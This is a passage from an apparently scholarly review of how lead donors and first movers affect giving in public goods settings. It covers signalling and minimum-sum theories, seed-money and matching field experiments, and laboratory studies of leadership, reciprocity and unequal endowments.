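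Andreoni offers a better reason for the rich to lead, which is that somebody has to be willing to. In his model, a proposed building may be useless, fair or excellent, and anyone can pay a small sum to find out. A person who discovers that it is only fair would like the others to think it excellent, so a person who discovers that it is excellent has to give an extra-large amount to prove it. Any leader has to give away all her income above the same fixed level. A richer leader therefore gives more, but the total doesn't depend on who leads, provided that every candidate would have given something even to a fair project. (Real lead donors plainly keep more for themselves than their followers do. The prediction that they don't comes from assuming that everyone has the same tastes and cares only about the total.)

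Everyone would prefer somebody else to pay for the proof, so they may all wait. But the longer they wait, the less time they will have to use the building, and the less willing each of them is to lead. Poorer people stop being willing sooner because they miss the money more. Suppose the richest person would still be willing to lead in year 8, and the second richest only until year 6. After year 6 the richest has nobody left to wait for, so she would lead at once. The second richest knows this and won't lead shortly before year 6 either, so the richest has no reason to wait then. The same argument works back to the beginning, and the richest person gives immediately.

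This requires everyone to know who is most willing to lead. If people's costs of investigating differ and each person knows only their own, each waits to see whether someone else will move first, and the project is delayed. Andreoni suggests that fundraisers can shorten the delay by bringing several rich people together to share the cost of investigating, which would explain why lead gifts often come from a small group.

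The leader might try to avoid the extra-large gift by paying the followers to investigate. Andreoni shows that they would turn her down because they gain from staying ignorant. Suppose that proving the building's quality costs her the equivalent of $10 per follower, while a follower could check it for a cent. If followers stay ignorant, she has to give more, and each of them can then give almost $10 less. Each would therefore want at least $10 to make the one-cent check.

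Subsidizing lead gifts has a similar drawback. A lead gift convinces others because it is expensive for the donor, so Andreoni warns that a subsidy might achieve nothing or even backfire. He thinks it would be more useful for a government or foundation to choose projects carefully and make the first grant itself, particularly if proving a project's worth takes a larger gift than any single donor can afford. Followers also have to trust that the leader will pay, so charities usually collect the money early or make donors sign a binding contract. Some have sued donors who tried to back out.

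### Donors who want to match

A first gift can also attract others when nobody has anything to learn from it. Romano and Yildirim (2001), in *Why charities announce donations*, showed that a charity may gain from announcing gifts if donors care about more than the total, for example because they enjoy giving or want to keep up with other donors. If Bob's enjoyment of giving doesn't depend on what Sally gives, he still cuts his gift when she gives more, though by less than if he cared only about the total. His gift rises only if her giving makes him want to give more, as it may when he wants to keep up with her.

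Vesterlund points out that charities announce gifts while they are still asking for money, and that they encourage donors who would rather be anonymous to go public. This suggests that the publicity is not only a reward for donors, since a charity could reward them by publishing their names after the campaign had finished.

Huck and Rey Biel (2005), in *Endogenous leadership in teams*, worked out what happens when people dislike working harder or less hard than their partner. Their setting is close to Hermalin's orchard, except that everyone knows the value of the crop. If an hour's picking earns $10 for the pair, Bob and Sally each pick for 5 hours when they decide at the same time, whether or not they mind a difference. Suppose each loses half the square of the difference in their hours, and Sally goes first. She knows that Bob will pick for an extra half hour for every extra hour she picks,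 so she picks for 7 hours and he picks for 6. They earn $130 instead of $100, and both are better off after allowing for the extra effort.

A large first gift attracts other gifts if the follower is a conformist. If Bob minds a difference between their hours and Sally doesn't, she leads by picking for 7.5 hours and he follows with 6.25. If Sally minds and Bob doesn't, her example has no effect on him, so both pick for 5 hours. So if two people are equally productive, the less conformist one should lead.

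Huck and Rey-Biel also conclude that, of two equally conformist people, the less productive one should lead. Their equations don't support this. For example, if one person's picking brings in $8 an hour and the other's $12, the pair earn about $131 whoever goes first.

One study found that a pair containing a conformist will choose to work one after the other if both know each other's tastes. If they don't, conformists may lead and independent people follow, in which case the order has no effect.

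Returns in this orchard don't fall, so nothing offsets the wish to match. With street lighting, Bob would have to dislike the gap between the gifts enough to outweigh the lower need for his. There is some evidence that people respond to each other's gifts even when they learn nothing about the cause from them. Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund (2007), in *Leading-by-example and signaling in voluntary contribution games*, cite a field experiment in which churchgoers gave more when the collection baskets were open rather than closed. The person in the next pew is unlikely to know much more about the cause, so embarrassment or a wish to fit in seems a better explanation than new information.

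### Projects that need a minimum sum

The argument so far depends on each dollar buying some of the public good. But if a project needs a minimum sum, as a bridge does, one donor's gift can make another's more worthwhile until that sum is reached.

Suppose ten people each value a project at 15. It costs 100, and nobody gets their money back if they raise less than that. Building it would gain them 50 between them. Everyone giving 10 is an equilibrium, because each person is willing to give 10 if they expect the others to do the same. Everyone giving nothing is also an equilibrium, because a person who expects nothing from the others would have to pay the full 100 for something worth 15 to them.

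A lead gift of 80 leaves a gap of 20, which is more than the project is worth to any one person, so it is still possible that nobody else gives. A lead gift of 90 leaves a gap of 10. If nobody else gives, any one of the ten would gain 5 by closing the gap alone, so it is no longer an equilibrium for nobody else to give. The change comes at a lead gift of 85, which leaves a gap of 15, exactly what the project is worth to each person. In a 1998 paper, Andreoni used projects of this kind to explain why charities collect seed money before they appeal to the public.

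A gift of 80 is useful even though it doesn't rule out failure. With no lead gift, a donor who puts in a tenth of the cost pays 10 for a chance of getting 15, so he needs to think the others are at least 67% likely to pay their shares. After a gift of 80, his share is only 2, and a 13% chance is enough.

A gift of 90 doesn't guarantee success either, because each of the ten would prefer one of the others to pay the last 10. If they decide at the same time and can't agree on who will pay, in one equilibrium each pays with a small probability, and in about 64% of cases nobody does. The fundraiser can solve this by asking them one after another and telling each how much is missing, because the last person asked will pay if the 10 is still missing.

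Whether the lead gift attracts or replaces money depends here on what would have happened without it. If the ten would have given 10 each, a gift of 90 replaces 90 of the 100 they would have paid. If they would have given nothing, the gift brings in 10 from them and gets the project built. Neither result requires the leader to know more than the others or the others to want to match her.

Unlike the others, this explanation also predicts that seed money should have little effect if the charity promises to return every gift when the project falls short, because donors then have nothing to fear from failure.

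### What fundraising experiments found

Vesterlund describes a 1984 study of a 20-hour national telethon. During some periods the presenters read out the names of people who had pledged money and the amounts. Viewers pledged $771 an hour during those periods and $412 an hour when local performers appeared instead. The organizers were supposed to switch between the two every 15 minutes but often didn't, and they read out more pledges in the last three hours because it seemed to be working. The difference remains when the researchers leave those hours out. But some viewers may have waited to call until they could hear their own names on television, so the study provides little evidence on whether viewers learned anything from the earlier pledges.

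List and Lucking-Reiley (2002), in *The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving*, ran a more careful test. They wrote to 3,000 households in central Florida on behalf of a university's new environmental research centre. All had incomes above $70,000 and had given to charity before. The researchers randomly divided the households into six groups of 500 and asked each group to help buy a separate $3,000 computer. They told the households that the centre already had 10%, 33% or 67% of the price. At each level, they promised one group a refund if the appeal fell short and told the other that the centre would spend the money on something else. The next table combines the two groups at each level.

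| Seed money | Still needed per computer | Households that gave | Average gift | Raised from 1,000 households |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $2,700 | 3.7% | $16 | $581 |
| 33% | $2,000 | 6.4% | $26 | $1,668 |
| 67% | $1,000 | 8.2% | $40 | $3,260 |

People who received the last letter gave 5.6 times as much as those who received the first. More people gave, and their gifts were larger. If donors had responded only to the remaining need, those who received the last letter would have given the least. Both groups in the last row gave well over the $1,000 that the centre had asked for.

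The minimum-sum theory correctly predicts that seed money increases donations. But it also predicts that donations will jump from nothing to the full price at some level of seed money, and they rose gradually. The refund groups are a bigger problem for the theory. The promise of a refund already protected them from wasting their money, yet their donations still rose with the seed money, from $379 to $863 to $1,775, much as they did in the groups without a refund. List and Lucking-Reiley concluded that the theory might be predicting the right effect for the wrong reason, and they thought Vesterlund's explanation was more promising.

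The experiment doesn't show that this explanation is correct. Recipients learned from the letters only that the centre had already obtained some funds, not who had given them or whether the donor knew anything about the centre. List and Lucking-Reiley suggest that the university itself acted as the informed leader. But recipients may also have taken the seed money as a hint about how much to give, or liked the idea of finishing something that was nearly complete. Across the letters, more seed money also meant that less remained to be raised. Changing the price of the computer along with the seed money, to keep the remaining sum constant, would have separated these explanations better. The experiment also had no group without seed money, and the researchers thought 10% might have looked worse than nothing.

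The figures also show that extra seed money can bring in less than it costs. Raising the seed from $300 to $2,000 per computer brought in about $1,340 more from each group, so a charity that took the extra $1,700 from its own budget would have lost money. The larger seed was worthwhile only if someone else provided it, or if the centre was going to spend the money on the computer anyway.

In *Matched Fundraising*, Huck and Rasul (2010) worked with the Bavarian State Opera to send letters about a charitable project to 14,000 regular opera-goers. Some letters mentioned no other donor, and others announced that an anonymous donor had already given €60,000. The average gift was about €74 when the letter mentioned no other donor and €132 when it announced the €60,000 gift. Slightly less than 4% of people gave in each case.

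Opera-goers who knew that the project already had €60,000 gave more to it, which is strong evidence against full crowding out. It is weaker evidence that they were learning about the project's quality. If the lead gift had persuaded doubters that the project was good, more people should have given, but only the size of the gifts changed. That looks more like people adjusting their idea of a suitable amount. In Vesterlund's model, a lead gift signals quality only if the other donors know who gave it, because they have to judge whether that person is likely to have investigated. The opera-goers knew only that somebody had thought the project worth €60,000, though that may have been enough for some of them.

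Huck, Rasul and Shephard (2015), in *Comparing Charitable Fundraising Schemes*, followed this with a mailing to 25,000 opera-goers, varying whether there was a lead donor and how that donor's money was used to match other gifts. In a review of this work, *Why a Lead Gift Often Beats a Match*, Huck advises charities to announce large gifts they have already received and to reserve matching for donors who couldn't otherwise afford to give. He bases this exception on an experiment with 185,000 people in Kyrgyzstan, where matching raised total giving by 37%, and suggests that poor donors are far more sensitive to price. Results from regular visitors to a Munich opera house may therefore be a bad guide to how people with low incomes react to a rich donor's gift.

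The closest field test of signalling kept the offer the same and varied whether the letter named the lead donor. Karlan and List (2020), in *How Can Bill and Melinda Gates Increase Other People's Donations*, compared letters that named the Gates Foundation as the source of a matching grant with letters that left the source unnamed. Among people who had not given to the charity before, naming the foundation raised average revenue per letter by 51%, or 11.8 cents, which implies a rise from about 23 cents to 35. The chance that a recipient would give rose by 26%, so the average gift must also have risen by about a fifth.

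The charity's need and the price of giving were the same in both letters, which leaves the foundation's name as the explanation. The foundation is well known for employing people to evaluate projects. People who had never given to the charity presumably knew least about it, so the name should be most informative to them. The result fits Vesterlund's and Andreoni's theories better than any result from the Florida or Munich experiments. Fame may still explain part of it, since a famous name is more likely to hold a reader's attention, and some people may enjoy giving alongside a celebrity. A letter naming an equally famous donor with no reputation for checking charities would help to show how much of the 51% came from trust in the foundation's judgement.

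## Do followers copy a leader because they learn from it or because they return a favour?

A charity can't easily tell why a name like the Gates Foundation's attracts gifts, because it doesn't control what its donors already know. An experimenter can control what followers know about the value of a public good. If followers copy a leader even when they know exactly what the good is worth, they can't be learning its value from her. If they copy her only when they don't know, they are more likely to be learning from her. Potters and colleagues designed an experiment to make this comparison.

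### The same game with and without a secret

The experiment paired 192 students at the University of Nottingham as leaders and followers. Each player could keep 40 pence or give it up. Giving it up paid both players the same amount, which was nothing, 30 pence or 60 pence with equal probability. These are returns of 0, 0.75 and 1.5 per unit contributed. The leader always knew the amount before she chose.

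Contributing pays for itself when the return is 60 pence and is a waste when the return is zero, so only the middle return creates a free-rider problem. At that return, a player who contributes loses 10 pence but gives the partner 30, so each ends up with 60 pence if both contribute and 40 if neither does.

The experiment had four versions. The follower either knew the return or knew only that the three amounts were equally likely, and he either saw the leader's choice or didn't. Each student played one version for 18 rounds, always in the same role and never with the same partner twice in a row.

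The theory is the same as for the orchard with three possible crops. A selfish follower who doesn't know the return and can't see the leader's choice expects to get back 30 pence by contributing, so he keeps his 40. If he sees the leader contribute, he expects 45 and copies her, so she contributes at the middle return as well as the high one. If he knows the return, seeing her choice should make no difference to his.

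| Who knew the return | Follower saw the leader's choice | Contributions per session | Leaders contributing at 30 pence | Followers contributing at 30 pence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader only | No | 76.75 | 15% | 29% |
| Leader only | Yes | 117.25 | 75% | 64% |
| Both | No | 86.50 | 16% | 27% |
| Both | Yes | 80.75 | 27% | 9% |

The efficient number of contributions was 148 per session. When only the leader knew the return, every session with visible choices produced more contributions than any session with hidden choices. When both players knew the return, the difference between visible and hidden choices was no larger than chance would explain.

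Uninformed followers copied 81% of the contributions they saw and 92% of the refusals. A leader who contributes at the middle return loses 10 pence but gets 30 back if the follower contributes as a result, so she needs to raise his chance of contributing by at least 33 percentage points. Leaders who contributed raised it by 73 points, from 8% to 81%. Already in the first round, leaders who faced the middle return contributed 75% of the time, and followers copied 69% of the contributions they saw.

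### What followers did when they knew the return

Followers who knew the return did sometimes repay a favour. At the middle return, a third of them contributed if the leader had, and none did if she had not. Copying her cost the follower 10 pence but closed a 40-pence gap between them, since otherwise the follower would have had 70 pence and the leader 30. Potters and colleagues note a similar result in an earlier experiment with nearly the same payoffs, where 37% of followers contributed after a generous leader and 3% after a stingy one.

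This was too little to help the group. With a one-third chance of being copied, a leader who contributed only broke even on average, and most leaders refused. Followers who saw a refusal then gave nothing, whereas 27% of followers who couldn't see the leader's choice contributed. Reciprocity raised contributions after generous leaders but reduced them by at least as much after the others.

Copying the leader gained a follower only about 5 pence on average when she alone knew the return, so the wish to repay a favour may still have played some part. But at the middle return, followers who also knew the value lost 10 pence by copying, and only 33% of them copied a contribution, compared with 81% when only the leader knew. Most of the copying therefore seems to have depended on what followers thought they had learned from the leader.

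Weber (2015), in *The Economics of Effective Leadership*, draws the practical lesson that a leader can sometimes do better by telling followers less. The data on contributions support this, but there is little support in the data on earnings. With visible choices, players earned about £12 each when only the leader knew the return, and the reported choices imply about £11.90 when both did. The difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.69). Keeping followers uninformed added many contributions at the middle return, where each one is worth only 20 pence to the pair. At the high return, where each is worth 80 pence, nearly a quarter of uninformed followers didn't contribute, while informed followers almost always did. A leader would do better still if she could reveal the high returns and hide only the middle ones, provided followers didn't work out what her silence meant.

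### An experiment that found the opposite

Meidinger and Villeval (2002), in *Leadership by Signaling in Teams*, also tested Hermalin's model but reached a different conclusion. When followers could see the leader's effort, they responded more out of reciprocity than because of what they learned from it.

Potters and colleagues attribute the disagreement to differences in experimental design. Their own game has one equilibrium, in which both players act efficiently and earn the same. Meidinger and Villeval's game has several equilibria, all inefficient and with unequal earnings, which made it harder for players to work out what the leader's effort meant. Players in Meidinger and Villeval's game also met repeatedly, which gave followers more opportunity and more reason to return a leader's favour.

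Both results can be right. The Nottingham experiment shows that people can infer what a leader knows from her choice when the inference is easy and copying her is fair. Real teams are often more like the other game, since the same people work together for months and have no obvious way to judge a project's value from their boss's long hours. Reciprocity may matter more in those teams, even if the leader does know something the others don't.

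Abe, Kobayashi and Suehiro (2010) approached the question from the leader's side in *Experiments on the Emergence of Leadership in Teams*, by letting players decide when to commit. Each of two partners had part of the information about how productive the team was. Those with good news tended to commit to high effort early, and those with bad news waited and copied their partner. When both partners had all the information, nobody emerged as a leader. In a third version, the payoffs gave players a selfish reason to withhold their information, and leadership became rarer but didn't disappear. The researchers estimate that about a quarter of players in that version led in the hope of meeting a conditional cooperator. So signalling explains most of the leadership in their main game, and a smaller share of people will lead without it.

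### Would pairs choose to have a leader?

If both players earn more when the follower can see the leader's choice, both should want it to be seen. Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund (2005), in *After you*, tested this by having both players vote on whether the follower would see the choice, before anyone learned the return. The follower saw it only if both voted yes, which happened in 81% of 432 votes. Followers voted yes 99% of the time, and leaders 82%.

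Of the 24 leaders, 11 voted at least once in the second half of the experiment to hide their choice. Followers had copied 79% of these leaders' earlier contributions, compared with 87% for the other leaders. Being copied slightly less often may have discouraged them from showing their choice, although showing it would still have earned them more.

Failing to agree was worse than never having had the option. When the vote failed, leaders contributed at the high return only 69% of the time, even though contributing pays for itself there. When the experimenters simply hid the choice, they did so 98% of the time. Followers also gave less after a failed vote, perhaps because they saw no reason to help a leader who had refused to be watched. Potters and colleagues conclude that a fundraiser should impose the order and announce the informed donor's gift. Pairs that agreed to it contributed slightly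 more than pairs that had it imposed on them, but the difference wasn't significant, and imposing it avoided the failed votes. (The sessions with an imposed order also appear in the 2007 experiment, so the two papers are not fully independent evidence.)

### When there is nothing to learn about the good

In the standard laboratory game, everyone knows the return on the public good, so followers learn nothing about it from a first gift. The gift may still reassure conditional cooperators, because they know that at least one other person has contributed.

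Güth, Levati and colleagues (2006), in *Leading by example with and without exclusion power in voluntary contribution experiments*, found that contributions rose when one member gave before the others, and rose further if that leader could exclude members from the group. It made no significant difference whether the same person always led or the members took turns. When groups could decide whether to have a leader, only a minority managed to install one, although groups with leaders did much better.

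The leader's earnings suggest why. The groups had four members with 25 tokens each, and each token in the shared account paid every member 0.4 tokens. The next table shows earnings calculated from the average contributions in groups with no leader and in groups with a permanent leader who could not exclude anyone.

| | Tokens given | Tokens earned |
|---|---|---|
| Member of a group without a leader | 10.1 | 31.0 |
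| Leader | 15.3 | 30.7 |
| Follower | 12.4 | 33.6 |

Everyone receives the same amount from the shared account, so a leader who gives 2.9 tokens more than a follower earns 2.9 tokens less. Here the leader earns slightly less than she would in a group without a leader, and the followers get the whole gain, so each member would like the group to have a leader but would prefer it to be someone else.

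Some people still volunteer to lead. *To lead or not to lead* reports that groups with voluntary leaders did better than groups whose leaders were appointed by the experimenters. In *Endogenous Leadership*, Arbak and Villeval found that many players offered to lead, some out of concern for the group and others more for their own benefit. Voluntary leaders made groups more efficient but had no more influence on followers than imposed leaders did, which the researchers attributed to the kind of people who volunteered. A group's better results under a voluntary leader therefore need not mean that followers respect a volunteer more.

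### How much a leader adds on average

*Leading-by-example* (Eisenkopf and Kölpin, 2023) combined individual decisions from 14 experiments that used the standard game. In all of them, groups kept the same members and leaders were chosen at random. Eleven of the experiments, with 369 groups, also had groups without a leader. Members of groups with a leader gave about 11 to 13 percentage points more of their endowment than members of groups without one.

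The experiments behind that average had very different results. In an experiment by Gächter and Renner (2018), groups without a leader gave 51% of their endowments and groups with one gave 48%. The figures for each experiment in Eisenkopf and Kölpin's working paper show a pattern by group size. The table gives averages for the two most common designs.

| Design | Groups | Without a leader | With a leader |
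|---|---|---|---|
| Four members, return of 0.4 (five experiments) | 124 | 45% | 47% |
| Three members, return of 0.5 (three experiments) | 144 | 29% | 52% |

Leaders made a large difference in groups of three and almost none in groups of four. Eisenkopf was an author of all three studies in the second row, so the gap could also come from something particular to how those experiments were run. Eisenkopf and Kölpin checked that the overall result holds when they leave out any single experiment, but that check can't detect a difference between whole sets of experiments.

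Their own model suggests a reason for the gap. Suppose a willing follower dislikes being ahead of or behind the others, and each token of difference, averaged over the other members, feels as bad as losing 0.8 tokens. In a group of four with a return of 0.4, he will give without a leader if he expects no more than 12.5% of the others to be free riders. Once a leader has given, the limit rises to 19% of the other followers. In a group of three with a return of 0.5, the limits are 19% without a leader and 38% with one. The leader's example reassures him more in the smaller group because she is half of the people he compares himself with, rather than a third.

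Contrary to the model, Eisenkopf and Kölpin found that leaders in larger groups gave more, though followers' gifts tracked theirs less closely.

### Why followers give less than the leader

Across the 14 experiments, leaders gave 60% of their endowment and followers gave 48%. Eisenkopf and Kölpin estimate that followers gave about 9% of their endowment plus two thirds of whatever share the leader gave. The average follower therefore gave about three quarters when the leader gave everything, and gave less than the leader whenever she gave more than about 27%.

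An average of two thirds of the leader's gift can come from a mixture of followers who match the leader and followers who keep their money, so it doesn't mean that each follower gives two thirds. The mixture also lowers the gifts of those who are willing to match. They can see what the leader has given, but they have to guess what the other followers will do, and after a few rounds they have learned that some of them give little.

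Gächter and Renner studied these guesses directly and described leaders as "belief managers". At the start, the leader's gift strongly shaped what followers expected of each other and what they gave. In later rounds, followers paid more attention to what other followers had given before than to the leader's current gift. A leader who starts with a small gift may therefore find it hard to raise followers' gifts by giving a large one later.

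### Why leaders keep giving

In other experiments, leaders were also conditional cooperators, giving about as much as they expected their followers to give. If leaders had no other motive, they would lower their contributions towards the followers' level, followers would again give less than the leaders, and leaders would soon contribute no more than anyone else.

Eisenkopf and Kölpin found that leaders began by contributing about 10 percentage points more than their followers, and the gap didn't narrow. After allowing for differences between the experiments, they estimated that both leaders and followers cut their contributions by about 0.7 points a round. Contributions seemed to fall more slowly in groups with a leader than in groups without one, but the difference is not significant when one large experiment is excluded.

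A leader may gain from contributing even when her followers give less than she does. In a group of four where each token given returns 0.4 tokens to every member, giving one more token costs her 0.6 tokens after her own return. If each of the three followers responds by giving two thirds of a token more, she gets back about 0.8. She earns less than they do, but more than she would if she gave little and they copied her. This is why even a selfish leader may keep contributing in Eisenkopf and Kölpin's model.

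The calculation could easily be wrong, because the leader breaks even only if each follower adds half a token, and the estimate of two thirds is probably too high. Groups stayed together, so generous followers in one round may have led her to give more in the next, which makes followers look more responsive than they are. But followers who will meet the same leader again also have a reason to keep her generous. The followers in Nottingham had no such reason, because their partners kept changing, and when they knew the return, only a third of them copied a costly contribution. A leader who has no private information about the project and won't meet her followers again can't count on more than a third of them copying her.

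## What happens when the first mover is richer, gains more or ranks higher than the others?

In most standard games with a leader, everyone has the same endowment and the same return, so a follower who wants to do his part can give what the leader gave. If the leader has three times as much money, the follower has to decide whether his part is the same amount, the same share of his money or something else, and the leader may disagree.

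### What inequality does on its own

*Cooperation across the inequality divide* (Suchon and Théroude, 2025) pooled data on 7,650 participants from 24 experiments that used the standard game with unequal endowments. Most of the decisions came from games without a leader. Groups gave an average of 58.6% of their tokens when endowments were equal and 45.6% when they were unequal. Most of the difference came from richer members, those with more than their group's median endowment, who gave 43% of what they had. Poorer members gave 55%, about as much as members of equal groups.

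The gap between what poorer and rich members give widens as the group becomes more unequal. Suchon and Théroude measured inequality by the Gini coefficient, which is zero when everyone has the same amount and approaches one when a single member holds nearly everything. They estimate that poorer members give 56% and rich ones 53% at a Gini of 0.06, 53% and 41% at 0.25, and about 50% and 31% at 0.45.

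A group in which three members have 10 tokens and one has 30 has a Gini of 0.25. On these estimates, the rich member gives about 12 tokens and each of the others about 5, so she gives more tokens but a smaller share of what she has. Together they give about 28. The next table shows how the group could raise the same 28 tokens under three rules that people might consider fair, assuming each token in the shared account pays every member 0.4 tokens.

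| Rule | Rich member gives | Each other member gives | Rich member earns | Each other member earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal amounts | 7 | 7 | 34.2 | 14.2 |
| Equal shares | 14 | 4.7 | 27.2 | 16.5 |
| Equal earnings | 22 | 2 | 19.2 | 19.2 |
| Estimated behaviour | 12.3 | 5.3 | 29.0 | 16.0 |

Rich members give more than poor members, but a smaller share of their endowment. This is hard to reconcile with theories in which people mainly dislike unequal earnings, because a rich member who disliked this inequality would give a larger share than the others. People also seem to favour rules that suit them. In other experiments, participants paid more attention to the amount contributed when they were rich, and to the share of the endowment when they were poor.

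Suchon and Théroude suggest a simpler motive, which is that people like money but feel uncomfortable giving a different share from the one they expect of others. Suppose a member has an endowment *e* and expects the others to give an average share *ŝ*. If *α* is the return and *γ* measures the discomfort, the member's best share is

*ŝ* − (1 − *α*)*e*/(2*γ*).

With a return of 0.4 and *γ* equal to 30, a member who expects the others to give 60% gives 50% if she has 10 tokens and only 30% if she has 30 tokens. The richer member gives a smaller share because she has to give up three times as many tokens to move one percentage point closer to the others.

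Under this model, more inequality should widen the gap from the start, but it didn't in the first round (*p* = 0.93). The gap opened up during play. Perhaps rich members notice after a round or two that they are putting in more tokens than anyone else and cut back, while poorer members compare shares and see nothing unfair. If so, a leader might help most at the beginning, before each side has concluded that the other is giving too little.

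### Richer leaders

In *Leading by Example in a Public Goods Experiment with Heterogeneity*, Levati, Sutter and van der Heijden (2007) gave the members of each group different endowments and had one of them contribute first. Groups contributed more on average with a leader than without, but the increase was smaller than in groups with equal endowments. When participants didn't know the distribution of endowments, having a leader made almost no difference.

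The second result makes sense if followers care about shares. In the group with endowments of 10 and 30, a first gift of 10 tokens is either everything the leader has or a third of it. A follower with 10 tokens who wants to match her share would give 10 in the first case and about 3 in the second. If he doesn't know her endowment, he learns very little from her gift about how much to give.

Allowing the leader to exclude members didn't raise contributions significantly either, although it did in the equal groups that Güth, Levati and colleagues studied. Exclusion works best when everyone can tell who has given too little, but when endowments are unequal, members who give little can dispute how much they should have given.

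This experiment doesn't settle whether the leader should be rich because, according to Yu and Kocher's summary, leadership worked in it when members took turns going first, so poor members led too. Neitzel and Sääksvuori (2013), in *Normative Conflict and Cooperation in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, asked who should go first. Their model, in which rich and poor members disagree about what is fair, predicts that asking the rich first will raise the most money and reduce inequality the most. Groups in their experiment did contribute more when the rich went first than under the alternatives.

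Yu and Kocher, however, describe the same experiment as showing no benefit from a fixed leader in repeated play. Both descriptions can be right if the rich-first order did better than other orders but no order clearly did better than giving at the same time. The result would then help a fundraiser who has to ask people one by one decide whom to ask first, but it would not be a reason to ask one by one.

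A richer leader also has trouble showing that she is making a sacrifice. *Voluntary Leadership and Asymmetric Endowments in the Investment Game* (2018) reports on a game in which one player entrusts money to another, the experimenter increases it, and the recipient decides how much to send back. Volunteering to go first had a weaker effect when the players had unequal endowments. The paper's explanation is that a rich player can afford to lose the money she risks by going first, so her partner has less reason to see it as a sign that she wants to cooperate. Similarly, in other experiments that Yu and Kocher cite, followers responded less when setting an example cost the leader little or nothing.

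Showing followers how rich the leader is can therefore help or hurt her. They can work out what share she gave, which they need to know to match it, but they can also see how easily she could afford it. A rich leader who gives 10 of her 30 tokens may look more generous if followers believe she started with 10. The first effect seems to have been stronger in the experiment by Levati and colleagues, since leaders achieved more when followers knew the distribution.

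### Projects that need a minimum sum

The standard game sets no target total, so members can disagree about how much to raise as well as how much each should give. A project with a fixed price settles how much to raise. It also lets a rich member help in another way, by covering any shortfall the others leave.

In *Should Star Performers Lead or Anchor Their Teams?*, Corazzini, Cotton and Longo (2025) tested whether a group's richest member should contribute first or last. They recruited 360 people, mostly undergraduates, at a laboratory in Venice and put them in groups of four that stayed together for 12 rounds. Each round, one member of each group received 76 tokens and the other three received 48 each. They could contribute to any of 12 projects. Each project needed 132 tokens, 60% of the group's total, so a group could complete only one per round, and at least three members had to contribute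 to it.

Each token a player kept was worth 2 points. If a project attracted *X* tokens and reached its target, every member received *X* points plus a bonus. If it fell short, the contributors lost their tokens. The rich member preferred a project that gave them a bonus of 39 and the others 27 each, while the others preferred projects that gave them 33 each and the rich member 21. In half of the groups there was only one such project, so the other three members agreed on which was best. In the rest there were three equally good ones, so they had no single favourite. The table shows how often groups completed a project.

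| When the rich member gave | Others' preferences scattered | Others agreed |
|---|---|---|
| First | 76% | 71% |
| At the same time | 48% | 59% |
| Last | 63% | 79% |

When group members preferred different projects, they had trouble choosing one. A large first contribution from a rich member solved this problem by showing the others where to put their tokens. When the others already preferred the same project, they could find it without her help and mainly worried that contributions would fall short. A rich member who went last could see how much was missing and contribute it.

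Corazzini and colleagues therefore advise having the rich member give first when preferences are scattered and last when the others agree. With scattered preferences, there is strong evidence that groups succeeded more often when she went first than when everyone gave at once, and the difference was large (*p* = 0.009). The evidence that she should go last when the others agree is weaker (*p* = 0.058 against everyone giving at once). The evidence for choosing between first and last is weaker still, because each figure in the table comes from 15 groups, and the differences of 13 and 8 percentage points between the two orders could easily be due to chance.

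Everyone earned more in either order than when all four gave at once. When preferences were scattered, having the rich member go first raised her earnings from 145 to 186 points a round and the others' from 127 to 177. The 145 points she earned when all gave at once were no better than the 152 she would have had if nobody had ever contributed. When the others agreed, having her go last raised her earnings from 177 to 196 and theirs from 143 to 170.

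### Why nobody took advantage

In theory, whoever moves first can exploit the rest under both orders. Suppose the rich member goes last and the others have put 56 tokens into their favourite project. Completing it would take all 76 of her tokens, which are worth 152 points to her, but would earn her 153 points. A selfish rich member would therefore contribute them, so the other three could give fewer than 19 tokens each. In the groups where the others agreed, however, they gave about 30 each to the projects that succeeded, and she added 48.

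In theory, a rich player who goes first can free ride by giving nothing. The others have 144 tokens between them, and each could give 44 to their favourite project. Each would give up 88 points and get back 165. But rich leaders gave between 50 and 61 tokens to successful projects.

The groups stayed together, so anyone who gave too little in one round faced the same people in the next. The experiment therefore doesn't test Varian's prediction, which is about people who contribute only once. But it does suggest that a rich donor who leads the same group year after year is unlikely to use the position to avoid paying.

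The division of the cost depended on how much the group agreed. Corazzini and colleagues emphasize that the rich member always gave more tokens than any of the others. As a share of endowments, the picture is less consistent:

| Share of endowment given to successful projects | Rich member | Each other member |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences scattered, rich member first | 80% | 64% |
| Preferences scattered, at the same time | 82% | 65% |
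| Preferences scattered, rich member last | 80% | 57% |
| Others agreed, rich member first | 66% | 76% |
| Others agreed, at the same time | 57% | 79% |
| Others agreed, rich member last | 63% | 62% |

When preferences were scattered, the rich member gave a larger share than the others. But those groups most often completed her favourite project, so she was also paying for something she particularly wanted. When the others agreed on a different favourite, groups usually completed that one, and she gave a smaller share than they did unless she went last. She seems to have paid partly according to her wealth and partly according to what she gained from the project.

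Going first also gave the rich member some influence over which project the group chose. When the others agreed on a favourite and everyone gave at once, no group completed the rich member's favourite. When she went first, groups completed hers in 31% of rounds and the others' favourite in 37%, down from 59%. Corazzini and colleagues conclude that a majority that agrees gets the project it wants whatever the order of giving. Their figures support this when the rich member gave last or at the same time as the others, but much less clearly when she went first. The others still earned more when she went first than when everyone gave at once, because they gained more from completing their second-best project than from completing none.

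Every group in the experiment had one rich member, so the results show when a rich member should give, but not whether a rich leader achieves more than an ordinary one would. Part of the benefit of a rich leader may come simply from having someone go first.

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change* (Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues, 2011), groups saved up over several rounds to avert a simulated climate disaster that might cost them their remaining money. Groups with unequal wealth were less likely to reach the target. Those that did reach it tended to have rich players who gave more early on, which reduced the inequality. All players chose at the same time in each round, and nobody assigned the rich to lead. The early gifts may have encouraged the others to give, but groups with generous rich players may also have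 had generous poor ones.

These results help explain why rich leaders look more useful in some experiments than in others. In the standard game, a follower always loses money by matching a rich leader's share, and he can find a reason to think she should have given more. When a project needs a fixed sum, her gift reduces what he has to pay for the project, and if he refuses because the division is unfair, he may get nothing.

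### Leaders who gain more from the good

In Varian's theory, who should go first depends on how much each member gains from the good. Yu and Kocher studied these differences in the standard game, so their results are about the effect of leading by example and don't test his prediction. Their 236 participants in Munich played in groups of four for ten rounds and each received 20 tokens per round. Every token put in the shared account paid 0.8 tokens to each of two members and 0.4 to each of the other two.

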